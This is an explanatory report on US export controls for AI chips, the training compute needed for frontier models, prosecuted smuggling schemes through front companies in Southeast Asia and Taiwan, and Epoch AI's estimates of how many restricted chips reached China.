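# How sanctioned states obtain AI training compute through smuggled chips and rented foreign cloud

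## What do the export controls restrict, and what does training a large model require?

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips. In October 2022 the United States began restricting their sale to China, and it later extended the restrictions to more countries. It does this through export controls, which are rules that require a government licence to ship certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

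Some buyers in the restricted countries have bought smuggled chips through front companies, which pose as the real customer and pass the goods on. Others use chips that stay in a third country, usually by renting them from a data centre there, which is called remote access. Both routes tend to leave a buyer with computing power spread across several places. A state might be able to combine these chips to train a model that the controls were meant to prevent it from training. That depends on what the rules cover and on how much computing power and communication between chips a training run needs.

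### Sanctions and export controls

The phrase "sanctioned state" fits Russia, Iran and North Korea better than it fits China. The United States bars most trade and finance with Iran and North Korea. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it has also cut major Russian banks off from the dollar and banned the sale of a very wide range of goods to Russia, including ordinary computer hardware. These measures are in their own part of the US regulations, and when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the AI chip controls, it made only small conforming edits to its sanctions on Russia and Belarus.

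The restrictions on China are narrower. Chinese companies trade heavily with the United States and can buy most American goods without a licence. The US restricts sales to them of a fairly short list of technologies, with advanced AI chips and the machines for making them near the top.

People use "sanctioned" for both situations partly because the chip rules now treat the countries much alike. The rules use Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Afghanistan, Belarus, Cuba and Nicaragua. A restricted buyer is any company or state body that is not allowed to buy advanced US chips freely because of where it, or its ultimate parent, is based. The difference between the two regimes still matters because a Russian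 laboratory may struggle to pay a foreign supplier at all, while a Chinese one usually can.

### The chip rules from 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the controls in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment. The rule covered a chip only if it met thresholds for both computing speed and the rate of data transfer to and from other chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's digest, gives the second threshold as 600 gigabytes a second. The new control-list entry for chips applied only to China. BIS adopted a "presumption of denial" for most applications, meaning that it refuses them unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

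The communication test left an obvious opening. Nvidia made two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that kept most of the computing speed of its leading products and slowed the links between chips. A year later BIS closed the gap. Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, reported that officials expected the October 2023 changes to capture both products. BIS dropped the link-speed test and judged chips on arithmetic alone, using a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

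TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. By industry convention it counts as two operations, which is why the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The National Law Review (2026) gives 15,832. The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip handles twice as many of them per second and each counts for half as much. When different bit lengths give different results, the TPP is the highest result. Manufacturers often advertise a doubled speed for data containing many zeros, but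 BIS disregards it.

A chip needs a licence at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's figure. BIS added a second test for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and high performance for their silicon area. Without it, a buyer could have combined many smaller chips, each under the limit, into something as powerful as the restricted ones. In 2023 the rules addressed this risk through the design of the chip, but not yet through the number of chips a buyer held. For a middle tier of weaker data-centre chips, BIS asked exporters only to notify it before shipping to China.

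The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies abroad. An exporter now needed a licence to ship controlled chips to any country if it knew they were for a company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore a restricted buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it wanted to stop such companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and training their models there. The rule plainly covered chips that a Chinese company bought for itself overseas, but it did not expressly address chips the company rented from another owner. BIS took up rented chips in a remote-access rule of November 2026.

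In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes as a worldwide licensing requirement for the most advanced chips. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. The rule never had much practical effect, although it seems to have left some sellers unsure which controls still applied. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the 2023 requirement for foreign subsidiaries had stayed in force throughout.

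Nvidia had meanwhile designed another chip for China, the H20. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of just under 2,400, roughly 15% of an H100's, and put it outside the 2023 limits. But its memory and its links to other chips remained fast, so it was useful for running models that were already trained. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or link speed, would need a licence too, which made communication between chips a criterion again. The government changed its mind that summer and began granting licences for the H20.

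The January 2026 rule is the largest relaxation so far. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those limits are just high enough to include Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but better memory, and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is well over the limit.

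The relaxation comes with heavy conditions. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment, and a product's sales to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales to customers in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its remote users, and the exporter must list any who are in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few other countries. The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for the rest of the D:5 group, for chips re-exported from third countries and for Chinese subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai but face a presumption of denial for the same chips in Malaysia.

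Few of the H200 chips that the US approved for sale to China seem to have reached the mainland. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that the US approved sales to 10 Chinese companies but that Beijing restricted imports to favour domestic processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026 for the whole product family that includes the H200. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs, so either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other periods or the count of chips is too high. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped the shipments but gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US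 approval* points out that the H200 was by then two generations behind the company's leading chips.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. In each step, the chips take a batch of text, use the current parameters to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and measure how wrong the predictions were. They then work backwards through the model to calculate the gradient, which is how much and in which direction a small change to each parameter would affect the error. The chips use the gradient to adjust the parameters, then repeat the process with the next batch, perhaps a million times.

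Training a large model is almost all multiplication and addition, measured in FLOP, with one FLOP being one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the backward calculation. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule therefore gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (also written 3.8e25), which agrees with the figure Meta published.

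No single chip could train a large model in a useful time, so developers divide each batch of text among many chips. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the text. Because each group sees different text, the gradients differ, and the groups have to exchange and average them before updating the parameters. Otherwise the copies would drift apart, and the developer would end up with many poorly trained models.

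The chips must exchange a gradient at every training step. A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so for Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes each, it comes to 810 gigabytes. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s and batches of up to 16 million tokens, which works out to roughly six seconds of computing per step. If Meta had split those chips between two cities joined by a line carrying 10 gigabits a second, sending one gradient would have taken nearly 11 minutes, and the chips would have been idle about 99% of the time. Engineers can hide some of the delay by sending parts of the gradient while the chips are still calculating the rest, but the transfer would still take about 100 times as long as the computing.

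Memory is an even tighter constraint. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters of this model alone fill more than ten chips, and training needs several times that space for gradients and other running records. Developers therefore split the model across many chips, which must exchange intermediate results many times within a single step, so even short delays slow training. To limit these delays, AI servers usually hold eight chips joined by very fast links, and operators put thousands of these servers on a dedicated network in one building or campus. A "site" here means one data centre or cluster whose chips share a fast internal network.

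Ordinary training methods are designed for one site, or a few close together with exceptionally fast connections. Researchers have since developed methods that relax these conditions, such as DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for many steps before the sites merge their changes.

### How many chips a run takes

An H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is its TPP divided by 16, or about 989 trillion FLOP a second. No real run reaches that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of peak speed that a run actually uses is its utilisation. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, so 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run site. Over 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds, one H100 then supplies:

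989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A thousand H100s supply about 3e24 FLOP in 90 days. At that rate, a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 12,000 H100s for the same period, which is in line with what Meta used.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4, a frontier model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 5e26 FLOP. Based on the output of one chip, that would require about 160,000 H100s running for 90 days.

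The number of chips needed scales with these assumptions. A developer willing to wait 180 days needs half as many, and one that achieves only 30% utilisation needs about 217,000. Training in 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, could in principle halve the requirement, though utilisation tends to fall.

Smuggled and rented holdings mix several kinds of chip, so it helps to convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. TPP gives a quick conversion. The values below come from the National Law Review, except the H20's, which is calculated from the chip's published speed.

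| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 3.4 |

By this measure, about 70,000 B200s would match 160,000 H100s. The conversion is rough because it ignores memory and link speed, which is why it undervalues the H20 for running models. It can also overrate a chip whose best TPP comes from very low-precision arithmetic, which a developer may not want to use for training. If the reported count of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is right, those chips could supply 5e26 FLOP in under four weeks, provided that one owner had them all and could run them as a single site.

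The 5e26 figure is a year old. No public estimate is known for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers do not disclose how much computing they used. The largest training runs have probably grown since Grok 4, so matching today's frontier would likely take more than the 160,000 H100s estimated for matching that of mid-2025.

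## How do restricted chips reach buyers in China?

Most of the public evidence about chip smuggling comes from criminal cases, in which prosecutors describe similar schemes. A company outside China orders servers from an American maker and certifies that it will use them itself. The maker delivers them to a country such as Thailand or Malaysia, where a local buyer needed no US licence until BIS changed the rule in November 2026. The buyer, or a shipping firm it hires, then repacks the servers and sends them to Hong Kong or mainland China.

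None of the accounts below rests on a trial verdict, so prosecutors' claims are only allegations unless a defendant has admitted them. The best-established facts come from guilty pleas, mainly those of Ting-Wei Sun in New York and Alan Hao Hsu in Texas.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The main official account, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, summarises the indictment and refers to the company only as "the U.S. Manufacturer".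 The company confirmed the connection the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and noted that it is not a defendant.

Prosecutors allege that the scheme began with brokers who had customers in China. Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for the firm's own use. The defendants and the executives then prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user so that Super Micro's staff would approve the sale. Company-1 was therefore a front company, although it did place and pay for the orders itself.

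Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants, the brokers and the executives used encrypted messaging apps to agree on how many servers to order and where in China to deliver them. Prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1 or the final customers. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* identifies Company-1 as a Thai firm and one recipient as Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which denies receiving the servers.

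Company-1 ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not publicly traced all of these to China, but they claim that at least $510 million of American-assembled servers went there between late April and mid-May 2025. If so, a fifth of two years' orders moved in about three weeks. The AI Diffusion Rule's 15 May compliance deadline may explain the hurry.

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed Company-1's growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. Company-1's payments for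 the servers passed through financial institutions in New York, according to the same summary.

Prosecutors say the real servers had already left for China by the time auditors wanted to see them, so the defendants filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working physical copies. Some were in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025. According to the indictment, as reported in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), Sun sent photographs and videos of the staged servers during one audit to an auditor who was elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense.

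In December 2025 the US Commerce Department did its own check, a post-shipment verification, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether exported goods are where they should be. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same dummy servers for the visit and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the inspection. It is unclear from the public account whether the officer realized the servers were fake or whether investigators already knew about the scheme.

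Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The details of his plea deal are not public, and the court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Sun has admitted conspiring to divert servers, but his plea does not establish the full dollar amounts or the guilt of the other two.

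Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Chang had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

Super Micro's board ran its own investigation and found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, Gerut (2026) reports. That finding does not cover Liaw, who had left the board. Singapore is also investigating. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

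### Other American cases

A similar plan failed much earlier, when the chip maker looked into the customer. The U.S. Department of Justice charged a Chinese national and two US citizens over orders placed in the name of companies in Thailand. In October 2023 one defendant, surnamed English, ordered a large batch of servers, 600 of which were to contain chips from a Californian manufacturer. The sale fell through after the manufacturer reviewed the order in February 2024 and could not verify the end user in Thailand. In April, English tried to order another 500 servers for a second Thai company and signed a certificate naming it as the end user, but that order also failed. These are still allegations, and by the prosecutors' account neither order put a server in China.

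In November 2025, the Justice Department charged four people with using Janford Realtor, a front company in Tampa, Florida, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors said the firm had never handled a property sale, despite its name. They alleged that the group exported 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments of H100s and H200s. The group allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China to pay for the chips.

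Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation in Texas, led to what the US Attorney there called the first conviction in an AI chip diversion case. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

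Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* summarises court papers that describe one shipment in unusual detail. Hsu had founded Hao Global in 2014, but it was inactive until October 2024, when he began buying chips from a supplier in North Carolina. He acknowledged in writing that the products could not leave the country without a licence. On 12 November he inspected the chips at the supplier, then filed shipping papers that described them only as "Computer Servers". The shipment left for Singapore on 25 November and continued to Hong Kong. His first sale was for $10.8 million.

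Hao Global had almost no assets of its own. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China funded the purchases, some of it from a logistics company in Hong Kong. Commerce agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta on 24 February 2025. The US Attorney said in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) that the authorities had kept roughly $100 million of chips from leaving the country. Prosecutors estimate that another $50 million or so reached China, about a third of the $160 million in the headline.

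The same operation led to charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, but the claims against them are allegations, unlike the facts Hsu admitted. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates bought chips through straw purchasers, who claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. An undercover agent watched them at work in New Jersey on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips and told them not to reveal that the chips were going to China.

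Changes in US policy on chip sales have also complicated at least one prosecution. In an Nvidia smuggling case in Houston, a judge ordered the Justice Department to produce unpublished White House communications about the decision to allow some chip sales to China. He withdrew the order in June 2026 and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

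The Earthmade case is newer and larger than Gatekeeper. Around the start of October 2026, federal authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade, a California technology company. They accuse him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers containing restricted Nvidia components to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. The case is at an early stage, and these are still allegations.

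### The cases in Taiwan and Singapore

In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted eight people over an alleged plan to resell 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips to mainland China. Super Micro had sold the servers to a Taiwanese company called Feihu Technology. The prosecutors have also charged a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch, whom they regard as central to the scheme. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, a Taiwanese newspaper report on a hearing in the case, describes the prosecutors' account.

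Super Micro and Nvidia sent staff to inspect Feihu's data-centre space in September 2025, before the deal was complete. Prosecutors allege that Feihu presented a price quotation from the data centre as a lease, and that the space could not have supported 130 such servers. The Nvidia manager allegedly knew this, concealed it from the company's inspectors and pressed Nvidia to speed up the sale. He also allegedly hid that Feihu was short of money and that the payments came from mainland companies.

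Super Micro delivered the servers in three stages. When Feihu received the first two machines, its original buyer could not pay, and an intermediary introduced two mainland customers instead. The plan failed with the last 56 servers, which Feihu wanted to send through Japan. Taiwanese customs required an export permit for strategic technology, and officials noticed forged information in the application. By then the other 74 servers had allegedly been diverted.

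The charges are breach of trust and forgery, and prosecutors have asked for heavy sentences of up to five years for the Nvidia manager. One defendant, a project manager at the data-centre company, denies any crime. He compared his employer to a landlord and told the court that customers in the industry commonly move their servers.

Singapore is using fraud law in a similar way. Alan Wei, an executive at the Aperia Group, pleaded not guilty there in July 2026. Prosecutors allege that he and three others misrepresented themselves to obtain servers with Nvidia chips and then rerouted them to China (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). He also faces a money-laundering charge. In both places, prosecutors mainly allege that defendants lied to suppliers or officials, so they do not have to rely on American export law.

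### Where the authorities caught the shipments

| Case | Alleged cover | Where the scheme ran into trouble | Status of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Southeast Asian company as end user | First detection not public; dummy servers shown at checks in August and December 2025 | Sun admitted conspiracy; Liaw denies the charges |
| Thai orders | Two Thai companies as end users | Chip maker could not verify the first customer | Alleged |
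| Janford Realtor | Florida property firm | Law enforcement stopped the last two shipments | Alleged |
| Hsu and Hao Global | Texas shell company, false shipping papers | Commerce agents stopped chips in Atlanta | Admitted |
| Gong | Straw purchasers, false brand name | Undercover agent in a New Jersey warehouse | Alleged |
| Keelung | Taiwanese company with data-centre space | Taiwanese customs questioned the last 56 servers | Alleged; one defendant denies it |

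All these schemes depended on a company that could plausibly buy the hardware and a false statement about who would use it. The most effective check came before the sale, when the chip maker tried to confirm that the Thai customer was real. In the Janford, Hao Global and Keelung cases, the authorities stopped some goods after other shipments had already gone.

The Super Micro and Keelung cases are more troubling for the controls because the sellers did check the customers. In both cases, compliance staff asked whether the customer had enough room for the servers. Prosecutors allege that they were given false leases or a misused quotation as proof, and that people working for the supplier helped. More paperwork may not solve this problem if some of a company's own employees want the sale to go through.

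These cases may not be typical of smuggling, because only detected schemes reach court. A successful front company with a cooperative supplier might leave no public trace. Researchers can search trade and procurement records for some of the shipments that prosecutors have missed.

### What trade records add

C4ADS, a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit trade, used customs data for its report *Covert Compute* (2026). It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. This trade was much smaller than the one alleged in the Super Micro case, at about half of one per cent of the value of Company-1's orders.

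According to Chinese government records, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, from companies without the relevant credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and its procurement search covered only about half a year. Its figures probably understate the trade, since smugglers have good reason to leave a chip's name off the paperwork. Its findings are also weaker legal evidence than a guilty plea. A customs record can show that a restricted product moved from Malaysia to Hong Kong, but not who knew the shipment was illegal. C4ADS writes only that these chips "likely" reached Chinese users.

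### Megaspeed

The largest importer in the C4ADS report is Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore. C4ADS puts its imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025, nearly twice the value of the orders in the Super Micro case. The report also describes a complicated set of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. No American prosecutor had publicly charged Megaspeed by late November 2026.

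Cloud companies need many chips, so the import figure alone is not evidence of smuggling. If Megaspeed had diverted chips, inspectors would find fewer in its data centres than it imported. US authorities have not published a count of missing chips, so it is unclear how many, if any, are missing and whether they went to China. Megaspeed could also have kept chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, which would be remote access, not smuggling.

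The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice departments made a joint statement on 17 November 2026 about the case, which is now a criminal investigation led by the Justice Department.

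Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), it says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Alice Huang, who took a controlling stake in 2023, left in August 2025. The Free Press Journal and Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* both report that Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports of an affair between them, and that Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November.

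On the day of his return, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send US-controlled goods to listed companies, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The department acted because it saw a significant risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that it happened. It had not added anyone to the list since October 2025.

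Experts disagree about how much the listing will achieve. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, pointed out that the department left out Footnote 4, a designation that extends an Entity List entry to more goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so McGuire argued that without Footnote 4 the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to them.

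Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already puts advanced AI chips under US control wherever they are made. Megaspeed would also need a licence under the new country rules, which BIS will presumably refuse because of the listing. This reading seems the better one, and it implies that the omission matters mainly for weaker chips made outside the United States. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sell list 17 months earlier, so the listing may have more effect on other suppliers and on the six linked companies.

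## How many chips have been smuggled into China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate a total that includes undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly what xAI owned at the time. The estimate covers only chips physically moved into China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

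Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. One estimate counts chips as they leave the legal supply chain (diversion), and the other counts them as dealers sell them inside China (resale). Every smuggled chip goes through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree. Both use Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and calculates the total. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

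### Counting diverted chips

The diversion estimate starts with 12 publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together nearly 90% of the total, while the smallest case involves a college student with six chips.

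Both large entries are uncertain. The Super Micro figure covers all of Company-1's orders. Prosecutors specifically allege that about a fifth of these reached China, but the indictment also claims that most of the servers went there, so the simulation uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. The evidence on Megaspeed is weaker. According to press reports, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI does not know where the other 50,000 are, so it assumes that anywhere from none to all of them went to China. It then reduces the total by about 20%, since some allegations may be false or exaggerated.

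The last adjustment is for schemes that nobody has discovered. Epoch AI assumes the known cases make up about 25% of all diverted computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%, though a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%. It bases this partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier shipments.

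A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. The middle of Epoch AI's range is about 106,000 H100-equivalents for Super Micro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. The other cases add about 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Reducing that by 20% leaves roughly 150,000, which is then divided by the detection rate:

| Share of diversion detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
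|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 |
| 80% | about 190,000 |

The full simulation gives a similar result, with a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate depends more on the detection rate than on any single case. Removing Megaspeed would lower the table's estimate for 25% detection from 600,000 to about 435,000, while assuming 10% detection would raise it to 1.5 million.

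Comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud are weak evidence for such an important number. A 25% detection rate also implies that the undiscovered schemes are together three times the size of the discovered ones. Large schemes probably attract more attention, as Company-1's growing orders did at Super Micro. If so, investigators may have found most of the biggest ones, and the true total would be closer to the low end.

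### Counting sales inside China

China does not prohibit the sale of chips under US export controls, so dealers advertise them and some talk to journalists. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them. Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

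The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, or 120,000 chips in total. Some buyers import chips themselves, and Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82% of the trade. Dividing by 0.82 gives around 145,000 chips for the year. At the low ends of the ranges, 38 vendors selling 204 chips each would sell fewer than 8,000 in total. At the high ends, 150 vendors selling 12,000 each would sell 1.8 million. The average vendor's sales are very uncertain, and a few large vendors could account for most of the market.

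*Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times investigation, estimates from sales contracts and interviews that distributors sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips during the three months in 2025 when the US blocked sales of the H20. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents, with Nvidia's B200 making up just over half. One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold about $400 million worth. Epoch AI therefore allows for a single vendor selling up to 40,000 chips a year during that period.

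The resale estimate for both years together has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI repeatedly takes one random result from each simulation and averages them, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, which is higher than 615,000, the simple average of 530,000 and 700,000, even though the lower estimate has more weight.

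This happens because both estimates have a long tail of very high values. Suppose each method were equally likely to give 200,000, 500,000 or 1 million, for a median of 500,000. There are nine equally likely pairs of results, and the median of their averages is 600,000, because a single high result pulls up the average of any pair it is in. Averaging also makes extreme estimates rarer, since both methods have to give an extreme result at once. Here, the chance of an estimate of 1 million falls from one in three with either method alone to one in nine with the average.

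The combined range is therefore narrower than either of the original two, which is reasonable only if the methods' errors tend to differ. But the methods share some evidence. Three large brokers' deals appear in both sets of cases, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the alleged Super Micro scheme. If misleading reporting affects both methods, the true uncertainty is wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

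### How independent are the other estimates?

Two earlier estimates are lower but fall within Epoch AI's range. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist's median forecast for 2024 was only 12,500 chips. Their median grew about elevenfold once journalists began reporting large deals.

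The study simulates two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, which CNAS describes, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China. A search of three Chinese online marketplaces for the same study found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. The study describes these data as "patchy and likely unreliable", since sellers can list chips they don't have.

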